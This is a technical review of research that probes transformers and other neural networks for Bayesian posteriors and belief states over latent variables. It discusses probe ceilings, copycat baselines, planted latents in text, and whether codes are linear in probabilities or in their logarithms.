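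Zhang and colleagues tested their prediction on three-layer transformers with 128-entry activation vectors. They trained each on 10,000 sequences of 500 tokens, fitted probes on another 3,000 and evaluated the probes on 1,000 more. The data came from the Beta model above, a Gaussian with unknown mean and precision, and an exponential distribution with unknown rate. Linear probes recovered the sufficient statistics in all three cases, and also on data with shifted priors. For the Gaussian, probes also recovered the posterior moments, although a probe with a hidden layer did so more accurately than a linear one.

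### Choosing among 784 rectangles

The second kind of data comes from one of a finite list of hypotheses, as with the two-type source. The posterior over the hypotheses is a predictive sufficient statistic because it supplies all the weights for averaging their predictions. Zhang and colleagues used the 784 possible rectangles with corners on an 8-by-8 grid. The network received points drawn uniformly from one rectangle, and the probe had to output a probability for each of the 784.

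| Points seen | Grid spacing | Accuracy | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | equal | 87.3% | 0.173 |
| 50 | equal | 99.5% | 0.008 |
| 20 | unequal | 66.0% | 0.290 |
| 50 | unequal | 88.5% | 0.159 |

Zhang and colleagues call the accuracies high for so many classes and attribute the lower ones to task difficulty. But twenty points don't always determine the rectangle, so missing information could explain part of the shortfall. The best guess is the smallest grid rectangle that contains all the points, and it is right if at least one point fell in each outermost row and column of the true rectangle. The best possible accuracy is therefore 97.9% with equal spacing, and between 92% and 95% with unequal spacing, depending on whether the grid starts with a wide or a narrow cell. Missing information thus explains little of the shortfall, and where accuracy is 66%, most of the error must come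 from the network or the probe.

### Belief states

In the third kind of data the latent changes as the text goes on. A hidden Markov model is a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. The belief state is the posterior over its current hidden state, updated at each token. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write it as a row vector η with one entry per state. For each token x there is a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, starting in state i, emits x and moves to state j. When x arrives, the new belief state is

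η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. The numerator adds up, for each possible new state, all the ways of emitting x and ending there. The denominator is the probability that the old belief state gave to x, and dividing by it makes the entries sum to one. The update uses only the previous belief state and the new token, so an observer who follows it can forget all earlier tokens. The calculation for the switching source was a two-state case of this rule.

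One example in Shai and colleagues is a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who starts at an unknown point must work out which of the three comes next.

| Tokens seen | P(fixed 0 is next) | P(fixed 1 is next) | P(random bit is next) | P(next token is 1) | P(token after that is 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
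| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The observer knows nothing about the state in the first row and everything in the last, but the next-token prediction is the same in both. The belief states differ only in their predictions for later tokens.

For hidden Markov models, Zhang and colleagues predict that the activations after n tokens encode the posterior over the hidden state that will generate token n + 1. They tested this with four hidden states and 64 possible tokens. A probe recovered that posterior with an accuracy of 90.8% and a squared loss of 0.011. A probe on the activations one token later recovered the same posterior with an accuracy of only 66.6%, though this varied widely between training runs. The network had still received all the text needed to compute the old posterior, so the ceiling on the probe's accuracy was still 100%. The drop suggests that the network doesn't keep a posterior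 in an easily readable form after using it to predict the next token.

Another of their comparisons is less informative. They probed for the posterior that takes token n + 1 into account, with 53.2% accuracy from the activations before that token and 86.5% from those after it. The network had not yet received the token when it computed the earlier activations, so a low score there was unavoidable.

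### Attention can postpone the work

Shai and colleagues argue that a network would distinguish belief states that give the same next-token prediction because the difference may affect some later prediction, and a network that discarded it would then do worse. A recurrent network must keep this information, because the single vector it carries from one token to the next is its only access to the past. A transformer can use attention to look up earlier positions, so for transformers they only hypothesize that the information must be present somewhere across the layers at each position.

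Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, prove by example that a predictor's final activations need not contain everything the context reveals about the latent. In the example, the data are two equally likely sequences, ACA and BCB. The first letter determines the sequence, but the next token is C either way. A predictor can therefore compute the same final vector after A as after B, compute different vectors after AC and BC, and still have the lowest possible loss at every position. A probe on the final vector after the first letter would then identify the sequence only 50% of the time, although the ceiling given the context is 100%.

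Predicting several tokens ahead doesn't remove the problem if the model predicts each one separately. Hu and colleagues use the four sequences DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, where D means that the last two letters match and S means that they differ. After either D or S, each of the next two tokens is A or B with equal probability. Only the joint distribution of the two tokens distinguishes D from S, so a model that outputs separate probabilities for each token can give D and S the same vector.

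These proofs show that such predictors exist, but not that ordinary training finds them. An additional training loss can rule them out. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) train a small extra network to predict the transformer's final vector at the next position from its current final vector and the next token. In the ACA example, the vectors after A and B must then differ, because the same token C has to lead from them to different vectors. Teoh and colleagues prove that if both losses reach their optimum, the final vector is sufficient for predicting the entire future. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) adds the same loss to a language model, on the grounds that attention alone creates no pressure to compress the past.

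### Latents that prediction does not need

Even an optimal predictor of the whole future can ignore some latents. Suppose the source with the extra type 2, which behaves exactly like type 1, now begins with a token that identifies the type. The context then determines the type from the first token on, so the ceiling for telling type 1 from type 2 is 100%. But the difference between them doesn't affect any later token. An optimal predictor has to separate type 0 from the other two, but it can discard the distinction between types 1 and 2, and a probe for that distinction would then score 50%.

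Computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction, gives a general rule for what a predictor can discard. *What Is a Macrostate?* defines two histories as belonging to the same causal state if and only if they lead to the same distribution over futures. Shalizi's *Computational Mechanics* shows that the causal states are the minimal representation that allows accurate prediction. An optimal predictor therefore doesn't need to track how a latent varies among histories in the same causal state.

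Many latents that interest researchers affect later tokens. Weak and strong chess players choose different moves, for example, so estimating skill helps a model predict the games. The benefit of storing a latent is the reduction in loss, so a network with limited capacity might well drop a distinction that reduces loss by 0.002 nats and keep one that reduces it by 0.03 nats.

### The loss determines how much detail is necessary

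A network trained to classify needs to store less than one trained to give probabilities. Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, calls a representation Bayes-sufficient for a data distribution and loss if some function of it makes optimal predictions. For the two-type source after three tokens, one bit storing the majority is Bayes-sufficient for accuracy but not for log loss.

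His main example has a binary label Y, a sign S, and a level T from 1 to 5. When S is positive, the probability that Y = 1 is 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 or 0.95, depending on T. When S is negative, it is 0.45, 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 or 0.05. A representation that stores only S allows the same accuracy as one that stores both S and T, 75%, because the sign alone determines the better guess. The lowest possible log loss is 0.5623 nats with S alone and 0.5038 with both. Also storing an irrelevant third variable doesn't change the 0.5038 limit, but a predictor fitted on 10,000 examples had a slightly higher log loss with that variable (0.5073) than without it (0.5043).

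Sevetlidis then trained neural networks on noisy inputs generated from S and T. Some learned to output the more probable label, and others learned to output its probability. Probes recovered the sign almost perfectly from all the networks. When the activation vector was small, probes identified which of the ten probabilities applied 21.2% of the time in the label-trained networks and 47.7% of the time in the probability-trained networks. Guessing from the sign alone would be right 20% of the time.

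In the label-trained networks, the R² for the probability itself was 0.715. The sign alone explains 75.8% of the variance of the probability, so this score is no evidence that the networks encode anything finer than the sign.

A network may keep information that its training loss doesn't require. Sevetlidis trained image networks to recognise the biological family of an organism and then probed them for its species. The species probe was right 42.9% of the time with 512-entry vectors and 31.5% of the time with 64-entry vectors. All the networks started from a pretrained model on which a species probe was right 46.2% of the time, so the species information was probably left over from that earlier training.

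Next-token predictors usually train on log loss, which requires the full distribution over the next token. According to *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series*, a summary sufficient for the whole future supports optimal prediction of that future under any reasonable loss, not just log loss.

### A copy of the input is also sufficient

None of these arguments implies that the network must store the posterior explicitly. *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics* shows that any division of histories that predicts as well as the causal states is a refinement of them, meaning it makes all the same distinctions and possibly more. The finest refinement is the complete history, so a network that copied its whole context into its activations would satisfy every sufficiency condition without computing any posterior. Later layers could compute the prediction from the copy.

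A linear probe may be unable to tell the difference. Suppose the activations contain the three tokens x₁, x₂ and x₃ from the two-type source as separate entries. The log-odds of type 1 are

0.847 · (2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ − 3),

which is a weighted sum of those entries plus a constant. A linear probe for the log-odds would reach an R² of 1, although the network had done nothing but copy. For the switching source this would not work, because the correct update is not linear in the tokens. Zhang and colleagues checked for copying by probing the activations at the tenth token for the values of the first ten. The probe recovered the tenth token perfectly but the other nine only with considerable noise, so the network had probably not stored a simple copy at that position.

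## Do trained networks hold these posteriors?

Small transformers trained on simple random processes do hold these posteriors, and a linear probe recovers the exact posterior from their activations almost perfectly. For a latent hidden in text that looks like ordinary English, the best probe so far explains about half of the posterior's variance. But experiments on other kinds of network show that a probe can decode a posterior simply because the network has kept its inputs.

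### Exact belief states in a small transformer

In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained transformers on tokens from hidden Markov models and compared the activations with the exact belief states. Their main process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter matching its current state with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. An A is therefore good but inconclusive evidence for the first state, and it becomes weaker evidence about the current state with each step, because the state may have changed since.

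The transformer had four layers, 64-dimensional activations and a 10-token context. Shai and colleagues trained it only on next-token prediction, without giving it the hidden states or the posteriors. They then ran every possible input through it, computed the exact posterior for each, and fitted an ordinary linear regression from the final residual stream to the posterior's three probabilities. A perfect score was possible because the input fully determines the posterior.

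The belief states of Mess3 form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one hidden state. The regression's outputs reproduced this fractal closely, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

A regression with 64 variables can fit a pattern that isn't there, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression mapped every input to the centre of the triangle. When they fitted it on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest, the error stayed about the same. The fractal was also missing at the start of training and appeared gradually as the network's predictions improved.

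For Mess3, however, the next-token probabilities already determine the belief state. From the numbers above,

P(next token is A) = 0.114 + 0.659 · P(first state | context),

and the same holds for the other two letters. Any network that predicts Mess3 perfectly must therefore hold the belief state in its final activations in some form. What the experiment adds is that a linear probe can read it.

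### Beliefs that share a next-token prediction

Shai and colleagues used a second process to test whether networks keep more information than they need to predict the next token. The process emits two random bits, then a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match, and repeats. Suppose an observer knows the first random bit has just arrived. If it was 0, the next two tokens will match, and if it was 1, they will differ. Either way, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The process has 36 belief states, and many of them share a next-token prediction.

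The regression could not recover these belief states from any single layer, including the final residual stream, but it succeeded when Shai and colleagues concatenated the activations of all the layers. Distances between the true belief states explained the distances between the recovered ones better (R² = 0.95) than distances between next-token predictions did (R² = 0.31). If the layers had held only next-token predictions, the regression could not have separated belief states that give the same next-token predictions.

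This agrees with the argument that a transformer may keep such information in earlier layers without passing it on to the last one. It also means that a low score at the final layer is poor evidence that the network lacks the posterior. But I trust the result for Mess3 more, because joining the layers gives the regression at least four times as many inputs, and so more room to overfit, and because the shuffled and held-out controls were for Mess3.

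A network can predict well without representing belief states linearly, though ordinary training tends to produce linear representations. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which predicts the second process perfectly although its belief states are not linearly readable. Their own evidence comes from processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, and they did not test whether the networks use the belief states to make predictions.

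### Several latents at once

Real text depends on many latents. With five latents of three values each, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so a full posterior takes 242 numbers. Five separate posteriors take only 10, two for each latent. The separate posteriors are enough if the latents remain independent given the tokens, because the probability of any combination is then the product of the probabilities of its five values.

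Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether a transformer learns the full posterior or a separate posterior for each process. They ran five processes side by side, three of them Mess3 processes, and merged each set of five outputs into one of 432 arbitrary tokens, so nothing in the tokens showed that they had parts. After training, linear regression recovered the belief states of all five processes. The number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variance of the activations fell from about 100 at the start of training to 11 at the end, close to the 10 expected for separate posteriors and far below the 135 expected for the full one. Results were similar in networks with 480-dimensional activations, which had ample room for the full posterior.

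The latents also occupied nearly separate directions. Shai and colleagues varied one process at a time and counted the dimensions each one used. The five counts added up to 14, and all five processes together used 12.

They then replaced some of the tokens with random ones, so multiplying the separate posteriors no longer gives the exact joint posterior. Suppose two sources, each one of two types, emit their tokens as pairs, and half of the pairs are replaced by random pairs. After a first pair of (1, 1), each source is type 1 with probability 0.6. Multiplying gives 0.36 for both being type 1, but the correct value is 0.37. The product is too low because evidence for one source's type is also evidence that the pair was genuine, which makes the other token more credible. The transformers still settled into about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there if the noise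 was low and gradually used more dimensions if it was high. A probe can therefore find a good posterior for each latent even in a network that has the joint distribution slightly wrong.

As with Mess3, each of these belief states corresponds to exactly one prediction for the next output of its process, so the experiment doesn't show that the network stores anything beyond that prediction. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the result to two processes that influence each other. By step 50,000 of training, linear probes recovered both belief states with an R² of at least 0.992.

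### Pretrained language models

All of these networks trained on the process whose posterior they were supposed to hold, whereas pretrained language models have to infer an unfamiliar process from the context. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions closely matched the true distribution. Its activations formed smooth curves along which the mean or the standard deviation varied.

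Linear probes then classified sequences with a standard deviation of 100 by their true mean, which was one of nine values from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. Accuracy rose from 0.87 at the first layer to 0.99 at the last. The curves were bent enough that a probe trained to separate two neighbouring means worked only for nearby pairs, so no single direction in the activations separated the means across the whole range.

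These scores show that the model holds a good estimate of the mean, but they provide little evidence about whether it holds a posterior. After 100 numbers, the context almost determines the latent, because the average has a standard error of only 10 and lies within 25 of the true mean about 99% of the time. The remaining uncertainty would also barely affect the output, because it raises the standard deviation of the correct prediction from 100 to 100.5.

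Sarfati and colleagues also switched the mean of the numbers from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's predicted mean moved quickly to the new value, but its predicted spread widened and then took about 300 tokens to return to normal. They compared this with an ideal observer who assumes that the source never changes. By their formulas, 300 numbers after the switch, this observer would still predict a mean of about 392, with a standard deviation of about 196.

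The model clearly did not follow this observer, but it may still have been approximately Bayesian. An observer who allows for switches discards old evidence too, and training on real text, where the source can change, would favor allowing for them. When the source switched back and forth several times, the model adapted faster each time. A researcher who probed it for the posterior of an unchanging source would have found a poor match because that was the wrong posterior to test.

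Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) probed pretrained language models for exact posteriors in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they designed for the study. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. From position 15,000 on, linear regression recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. Scores were very low for shuffled or random belief states.

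A further control compared the belief states with next-token probabilities. For Mess3, where the two are equivalent, the activations showed no extra information about beliefs. For the other processes, the amount of extra information followed the theoretical prediction. Balcells and colleagues also altered the part of the activations that the probe reads. The models predicted about as well as before when the new value fitted the context, but much worse when it corresponded to an unrelated belief state. So the models seem to use this information.

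Two features of the study limit how far its results generalise. Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could already predict well. Also, the predictions of Qwen3.5-9B, the largest model, were typically about as accurate as those of an approximation that uses only the last three to five letters, so much of the decoded posterior may come from a short stretch of recent text.

### A latent planted in ordinary text

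Nobody can write down the exact posterior for the latents of natural English, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a latent of his own. He had a language model, Gemma-2-2B, write the training text for a smaller one, and steered Gemma by adding a fixed vector to its activations as it wrote. The vectors came from a sparse autoencoder, which describes activations as combinations of a few directions from a set of about 16,000. He picked eight directions that were nearly at right angles to each other, did not occur together in normal text, and changed which words Gemma chose.

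The latent variable is the single direction active at each token. Its eight values form a ring. At each token it keeps its value with probability 0.95 and moves to each of its two neighbours with probability 0.025, so it keeps a value for about 20 tokens on average. Jerpelea generated 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each, about 102 million tokens in total.

The optimal observer in this study computes the probability that the teacher would have assigned to each token under each of the eight directions. It combines these probabilities with the ring's transition probabilities in the usual belief-state update.

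The result is exact only because Jerpelea recomputed the intermediate values for earlier tokens, without steering, at every new token. A transformer normally stores these values, which would have carried traces of earlier steering. Recomputing them made each new token depend only on the visible text and the current direction.

Even this observer identifies the right direction only 76.2% of the time. Steering supplies about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence per token, or 1 to 2 nats over the 20 tokens for which the latent typically keeps one value. Identifying one of eight equally likely values takes ln 8, or 2.08 nats, so the latent often changes before the text contains enough evidence to identify it.

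The student was a transformer with 110 million parameters, trained from scratch on the text alone. For each layer, Jerpelea fitted a ridge regression (a linear regression that penalizes large weights) to predict the eight posterior probabilities from the activations. He fitted it on 4,000 held-out documents and tested it on another 1,000. As a control, he trained a second student on text in which the latent jumped to any of the other seven values with equal probability, and tested it on the same documents as the first.

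| | R² against the posterior | Accuracy for the true value | Share of the possible gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal observer | 1 | 0.762 | 100% |
| Student trained on the ring | 0.49 | 0.577 | 71% |
| Control trained on uniform jumps | 0.41 | 0.52 | 62% |
| Chance | 0 | 0.125 | 0% |

The observer's accuracy of 0.762 is the ceiling, and Jerpelea describes the student's accuracy as about three quarters of it. Guessing is right one time in eight, so comparing gains over chance is more informative. The student gained 0.452 out of a possible 0.637, or about 71%.

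The control's high scores show that most of this doesn't depend on the ring. Both students had trained on the eight directions equally often, and after enough tokens the text is enough to identify the current one. Having learned the ring helps mainly just after a move, when only the two neighbours are plausible. Jerpelea checked this by scoring only the part of each document before the latent first moved, where the ring is of little use. The two students scored the same there, which supports his explanation for the gap between them.

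He also found the ring in the activations. For each of the eight values, he averaged the student's activations, again using only text from before the first move so that no previous value could affect them. A circle fitted through the eight averages explained 38% of their variance at layer 11. Of the 2,520 possible orders around a circle, the true one gave the best fit. In the control, the true order did not fit unusually well. The first student had evidently learned which values follow each other.

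The study covers one kind of latent, one teacher and one set of directions. Jerpelea also did not intervene on the activations to test whether the student uses the posterior that the probe reads.

### Could the student have reached 0.762?

No probe on the student can beat 0.762 on average, but a student of this kind may not be able to reach that score. The observer has the teacher's probabilities for all eight directions. The student, with roughly a twentieth of the teacher's parameters, had to learn from unlabelled text that there were eight directions and how each one changes the probability of every word in every context.

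Weak evidence makes this harder. When a token carries less than 0.1 nats of information about the latent, fairly small errors in the student's word probabilities can outweigh that information. For the same reason, tracking the latent can lower the loss by only a small fraction of a nat per token, so the student has little incentive to learn it. Even a student that made the best possible use of its size and its 102 million tokens might well fall short of 0.762.

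The probe may also account for some of the shortfall. The 0.577 accuracy comes from the best single layer, and the experiment with random bits showed that a posterior can be spread over several layers. So the missing 29% is a mixture of what the student couldn't learn, what its training did little to reward, and what a linear probe on one layer couldn't extract. Training the same architecture directly on the labels would give some idea of how much of the missing 29% a network of that size could recover.

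### The copycat baseline

Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, question whether decoding a posterior from a network shows that the network represents it. They call a code sufficient if it contains everything needed to compute the posterior, and minimal if it contains nothing else about the input. An exact copy of the input is sufficient but far from minimal, so their baseline is a "copycat" network whose hidden layer repeats its inputs. If a probe can decode the posterior from the copycat, the probe itself is computing it.

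For the source with two types, even a linear probe given only a plain copy of three tokens matches the posterior probability with an R² of 0.98. A high score is therefore weaker evidence that a network holds the posterior when the posterior is a simple function of a few recent tokens.

Kalburge and Lengyel trained networks on three tasks from neuroscience:

- In cue combination, two groups of 50 simulated neurons respond noisily to the same hidden stimulus, and the network must estimate the stimulus. The strength of each group's response varies from trial to trial, so its reliability does too.
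- In coordinate transformation, each group responds to a different hidden quantity, and the network must estimate their sum.
- In Kalman filtering, the network tracks a hidden quantity that moves at random, using one noisy measurement per step. The optimal method, the Kalman filter, weighs each new measurement against the running estimate according to how reliable each one is.

The networks for the first two tasks had a hidden layer of 200 units, and the Kalman filtering network was recurrent and had 13 units. All came close to the optimal estimates. Kalburge and Lengyel then trained two nonlinear probes on each hidden layer, one to decode the posterior and one to reconstruct the inputs. If a network had compressed its inputs into a posterior, the first probe should succeed and the second should fail. This happened with a hidden layer they had constructed to encode only the posterior.

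In cue combination and coordinate transformation, the posterior could be decoded reasonably well from the trained network, but the inputs were about as easy to reconstruct from it as from the copycat. For Kalman filtering, the copycat kept the last 13 measurements. The trained network discarded more of the old measurements than the copycat did, but less than the optimal filter does. Its posterior was still considerably harder to decode than the copycat's, and became harder to decode as training went on. Reducing the network to five units, too few to store the necessary measurements, did not produce a compact code either.

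They also looked for a weaker kind of code, in which the posterior is linearly readable but other information may be present too. Most of the transformer experiments test for this kind. In cue combination, a linear probe worked well, but equally well on the copycat. In coordinate transformation, the posterior was more linearly readable than in the copycat, but a linear probe trailed a nonlinear one by about as much as it had before training. In Kalman filtering, there was little sign of a linear code.

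### From squared error to next-token prediction

These networks were trained to minimize squared error, which requires only the posterior mean. In cue combination and coordinate transformation, the network gives a single estimate per trial, so the width of the posterior never affects the loss. We have no reason to expect such a network to store a full posterior, and its failure to do so is weak evidence about networks that have to output probabilities.

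Kalman filtering is a more relevant test because the measurement noise varies between trials and the network isn't told how large it is. Once the filter has settled, it should give a new measurement a weight of 0.71 at the lowest noise variance Kalburge and Lengyel used (0.25) and 0.38 at the highest (1.25). But across their five noise levels, a filter that always used a weight of 0.5 would have a mean squared error only about 5% higher than one that knew the noise variance, so a network could perform almost optimally on this task while ignoring its uncertainty.

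Next-token predictors train on log loss, which usually rises when the posterior is wrong. Training therefore pushes them harder to hold posteriors than it pushed Kalburge and Lengyel's networks, and an optimal predictor for Mess3 must hold them. But log loss does not penalise extra information, and attention reduces how much a transformer must compress the past. Kalburge and Lengyel leave transformers to future work, and their finding about minimal codes could easily apply to transformers too.

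There is some evidence that small transformers compress their input. In the experiment with five latents, 95% of the activation variance fitted into 11 dimensions, far fewer than a copy of several tokens from a vocabulary of 432 would need. The other 5% could still contain readable information about the input.

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) examines where such compression happens. Its networks predicted the moves of a random walker that had to reach a fixed point after 20 steps. The walker's future depends only on its position and the number of steps taken, not on the order of its moves. Right after the first attention module, a linear probe could read the walker's average displacement per step and the logarithm of the number of steps. An attention module that weights all earlier moves equally computes this average, which discards their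 order. Recurrent networks reached the same optimal loss without forming such a separate stage, so the architecture as well as the loss affects how clearly a summary of the past appears in the activations.

Jerpelea's study includes a check much like a copycat baseline. He trained another student of the same size on unsteered text by the same teacher and probed it on the steered documents. This student could retain a document's words as well as the first one could. Its probe identified the current direction more often than chance, since the eight directions also occur in ordinary language, but its R² against the posterior was low. If retained words were enough for a linear probe to reconstruct the posterior, this student should have scored about as well as the one trained on the ring.

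## Is it the probability or its logarithm that can be read linearly?

An activation vector can encode a posterior probability of 0.7 directly, as its logarithm, or as log-odds of 0.847. All three carry the same information, but no linear probe can convert one exactly into another, because the logarithm is not a linear function. The belief-state regressions on small transformers predicted probabilities, whereas a logistic probe models the log-odds as linear in the activations. Both approaches have some theoretical support, and they can give different scores on the same network.

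### Two codes

In a probability code, the activations are a linear function of the posterior,

h = U p + b,

where p is the list of probabilities P(z|C), U is a matrix and b is a constant vector. If no two posteriors produce the same activations, a linear probe can recover every probability in the list, and also any weighted sum of them. The posterior mean is such a sum, and so is every marginal. The probability that a document is about sport, for example, is the sum of the probabilities of football, tennis and the other sports. The correct next-token prediction is also a weighted sum of the posterior probabilities, so this code is convenient for a network that has to predict.

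In a log code, the activations are linear in the log posteriors:

h = A ln p + b.

If the log-probabilities of the latent's values can be read linearly, so can the log-odds between any two of them. This is convenient for collecting evidence, because a network can update the log-odds of a fixed latent by addition. The output layer also works with logarithms, because the softmax exponentiates its scores.

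The log code cannot represent a probability of 0 exactly, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity and activations are finite. A network could only approximate it with a large negative number. This problem arises in the process that emits a 0, a 1 and a random bit in turn, where an observer who has seen "10" gives the random bit a probability of exactly 0 of coming next.

### How much the choice matters

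For a latent with two values, the posterior probability is nearly a linear function of its log-odds, L, between 0.2 and 0.8. The line 0.5 + 0.216 L matches the probability at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and is never off by more than 0.017 in between. The approximation quickly gets worse in more confident contexts, where the line gives 1.14 for a posterior of 0.95 and 1.49 for 0.99. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 changes the probability by 0.009 but the log-odds by 2.3, more than going from 0.5 to 0.9 does.

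For the two-type source after three tokens, a mismatch between the probe and the activation lowers the score slightly. If the only activation is the evidence count k (the number of ones), the log-odds are (2k − 3) · 0.847, so logistic regression reproduces the posterior exactly and attains every ceiling. Linear regression on the label can only fit a straight line in k. The best line, 0.5 + 0.303 (k − 1.5), has an R² of 0.364, just under the ceiling of 0.371. If the activation is instead the posterior itself, linear regression attains the ceiling of 0.371, while logistic regression falls slightly short, with a log loss of 0.485 nats instead of 0.482.

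| Ones (k) | Exact posterior | Linear regression on the count | Logistic regression on the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.073 | 0.045 | 0.101 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.348 | 0.265 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.652 | 0.735 |
| 3 | 0.927 | 0.955 | 0.899 |

Linear regression on a log code is too extreme in the most confident contexts and too cautious in the others, and logistic regression on a probability code does the reverse. Neither mismatch affects accuracy or AUROC here, because both probes still rank the contexts correctly.

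The loss grows with longer strings. The R² of linear regression on the count is n/(n + 5.25), which gives 0.488 after five tokens and 0.677 after eleven, compared with ceilings of 0.515 and 0.760. A researcher who used linear regression on eleven-token strings would therefore find a gap of 0.083 below the ceiling, even if the network had counted perfectly.

The code also matters when the probe's data set has a different base rate from the network's training data. Raising the share of type-1 sources from 50% to 90% multiplies the odds in every context by 9, which adds 2.197 to the log-odds. A logistic probe on a log code can account for this shift by changing its constant. If the activations hold the old probability p, the new posterior is 9p/(1 + 8p), and neither it nor its log-odds is linear in p.

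### The case for logarithms

Liu and colleagues derive a log code from next-token prediction in *I Predict Therefore I Am*. They assume that the latent Z is discrete, that the next token x depends on the context only through Z, and that the network predicts perfectly. Let h be the final activation vector and g(x) the output layer's weight vector for token x. The softmax then gives

h · g(x) − ln N = ln P(x|c),

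where N is the sum that normalises the probabilities. Subtracting the same equation for a reference token x₀ removes N:

h · (g(x) − g(x₀)) = ln P(x|c) − ln P(x₀|c).

Next they bring in the latent. By Bayes' rule, for every value z,

ln P(x|c) = ln P(z|c) + ln P(x|z) − ln P(z|c, x).

The left side doesn't depend on z, so they can average the right side over z without changing the left. The weights are P(z|x), the posterior given only the next token. The first term becomes a weighted sum of log posteriors, and the second becomes a constant for each token. The third is a remainder that they still have to remove.

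If h has m entries, m such equations determine it. This requires the diversity condition, which holds if m + 1 tokens exist whose weight vectors, after subtracting one of them from the rest, are linearly independent. Solving the equations gives

h = A ln p + b − remainder.

A vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens can easily satisfy the diversity condition when the activations have a few thousand entries, but small experiments often can't satisfy it. For example, the Mess3 transformer had 64-dimensional activations and only three tokens, so its outputs constrained two directions of the final vector, and the theorem doesn't restrict the other 62.

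Earlier results of this type generally assumed that the text fixes the latent, while Liu and colleagues allow some doubt, ε, about its most probable value given the context and the next token. Their equation with the remainder holds for any ε, but the remainder disappears only as ε tends to 0, and only if two further conditions hold. The total variation condition requires P(z|x) to differ very little from one token to another, and by less as ε shrinks. The coverage condition requires that replacing the next token barely changes any of the log posteriors. The theorem therefore doesn't establish a log code for a partially identified latent, such as a chess player's skill after a few moves.

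### What the softmax actually requires

The two-type source is simple enough to check the formula directly. It has two tokens, so one activation satisfies the diversity condition. An optimal network's output must equal the log-odds that the next token is a 1, where P(next token is 1 | c) = 0.3 + 0.4p. The table compares the theorem's main term, 0.4 times the log-odds of the type, with a straight line in the probability, 0.847 (2p − 1).

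| Ones minus zeros | Posterior (p) | Required output | Line in the probability | Main term of the log formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.323 | 0.339 | 0.339 |
| 3 | 0.927 | 0.712 | 0.724 | 1.017 |
| 10 | 0.9998 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 3.389 |

The output is nearly linear in the probability. The log formula becomes less accurate as the type becomes more certain, because the log-odds keep growing with the run of ones but the output can't exceed 0.847. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because P(Z=1|x) jumps from 0.3 to 0.7 between the two tokens, which violates the total variation condition.

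The log formula is still a poor approximation when the tokens are less informative. Suppose the types emit a 1 with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, so that P(Z=1|x) changes by only 0.02 between tokens. At a posterior of 0.99, the required output is 0.039 and the main term is 0.092, so the remainder is larger in magnitude than the output. The remainder is small in absolute terms, as the theorem guarantees, but the output and the main term are small too. The total variation condition shrinks the main term along with the remainder, because the weights on the log posteriors are the same differences in P(z|x) that the condition limits. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the log posteriors dominate.

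The softmax makes the final activations linear in the logarithms of the *next-token* probabilities, but how they encode the latent depends on the tokens. If every token is possible under only one value of the latent, then P(x|c) = P(x|z) P(z|c) for that value, and taking logarithms gives an exact log code. Words that occur in only one language come close to this. If each token is almost equally probable under all values, as with the weak source, the differences s are small, so ln(1 + s) is close to s and the result is a probability code. The latent that Jerpelea planted, which gave 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence per token, was probably nearer to this second case. Most latents in real text presumably affect some words strongly and others hardly at all, so their final-layer code could lie anywhere between the two.

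All of this also concerns only the last layer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no result for intermediate layers, where researchers often find the clearest linear representations.

### What the experiments can distinguish

Liu and colleagues first tested their theory on simulated data. They generated binary latents with random dependencies, turned them into binary observations, and trained a small network to predict a hidden observation from the rest. A logistic probe for the latents became more accurate as they added observations, and they take this as support for the theorem. But adding observations also raises the maximum accuracy any probe could reach, so accuracy would rise for any network that used them, however it represented the latents.

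For language models, they used 27 concepts with word pairs that differ in only one respect, such as "actor" and "actress" or an English word and its French translation. For each concept, they computed the average difference between the activations of the paired words and, separately, the weights of a logistic probe. In Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 models, each probe's weights lined up with the difference for its own concept much more than with the others. The result held when they used separate halves of the data for the two calculations and disappeared when they shuffled the labels.

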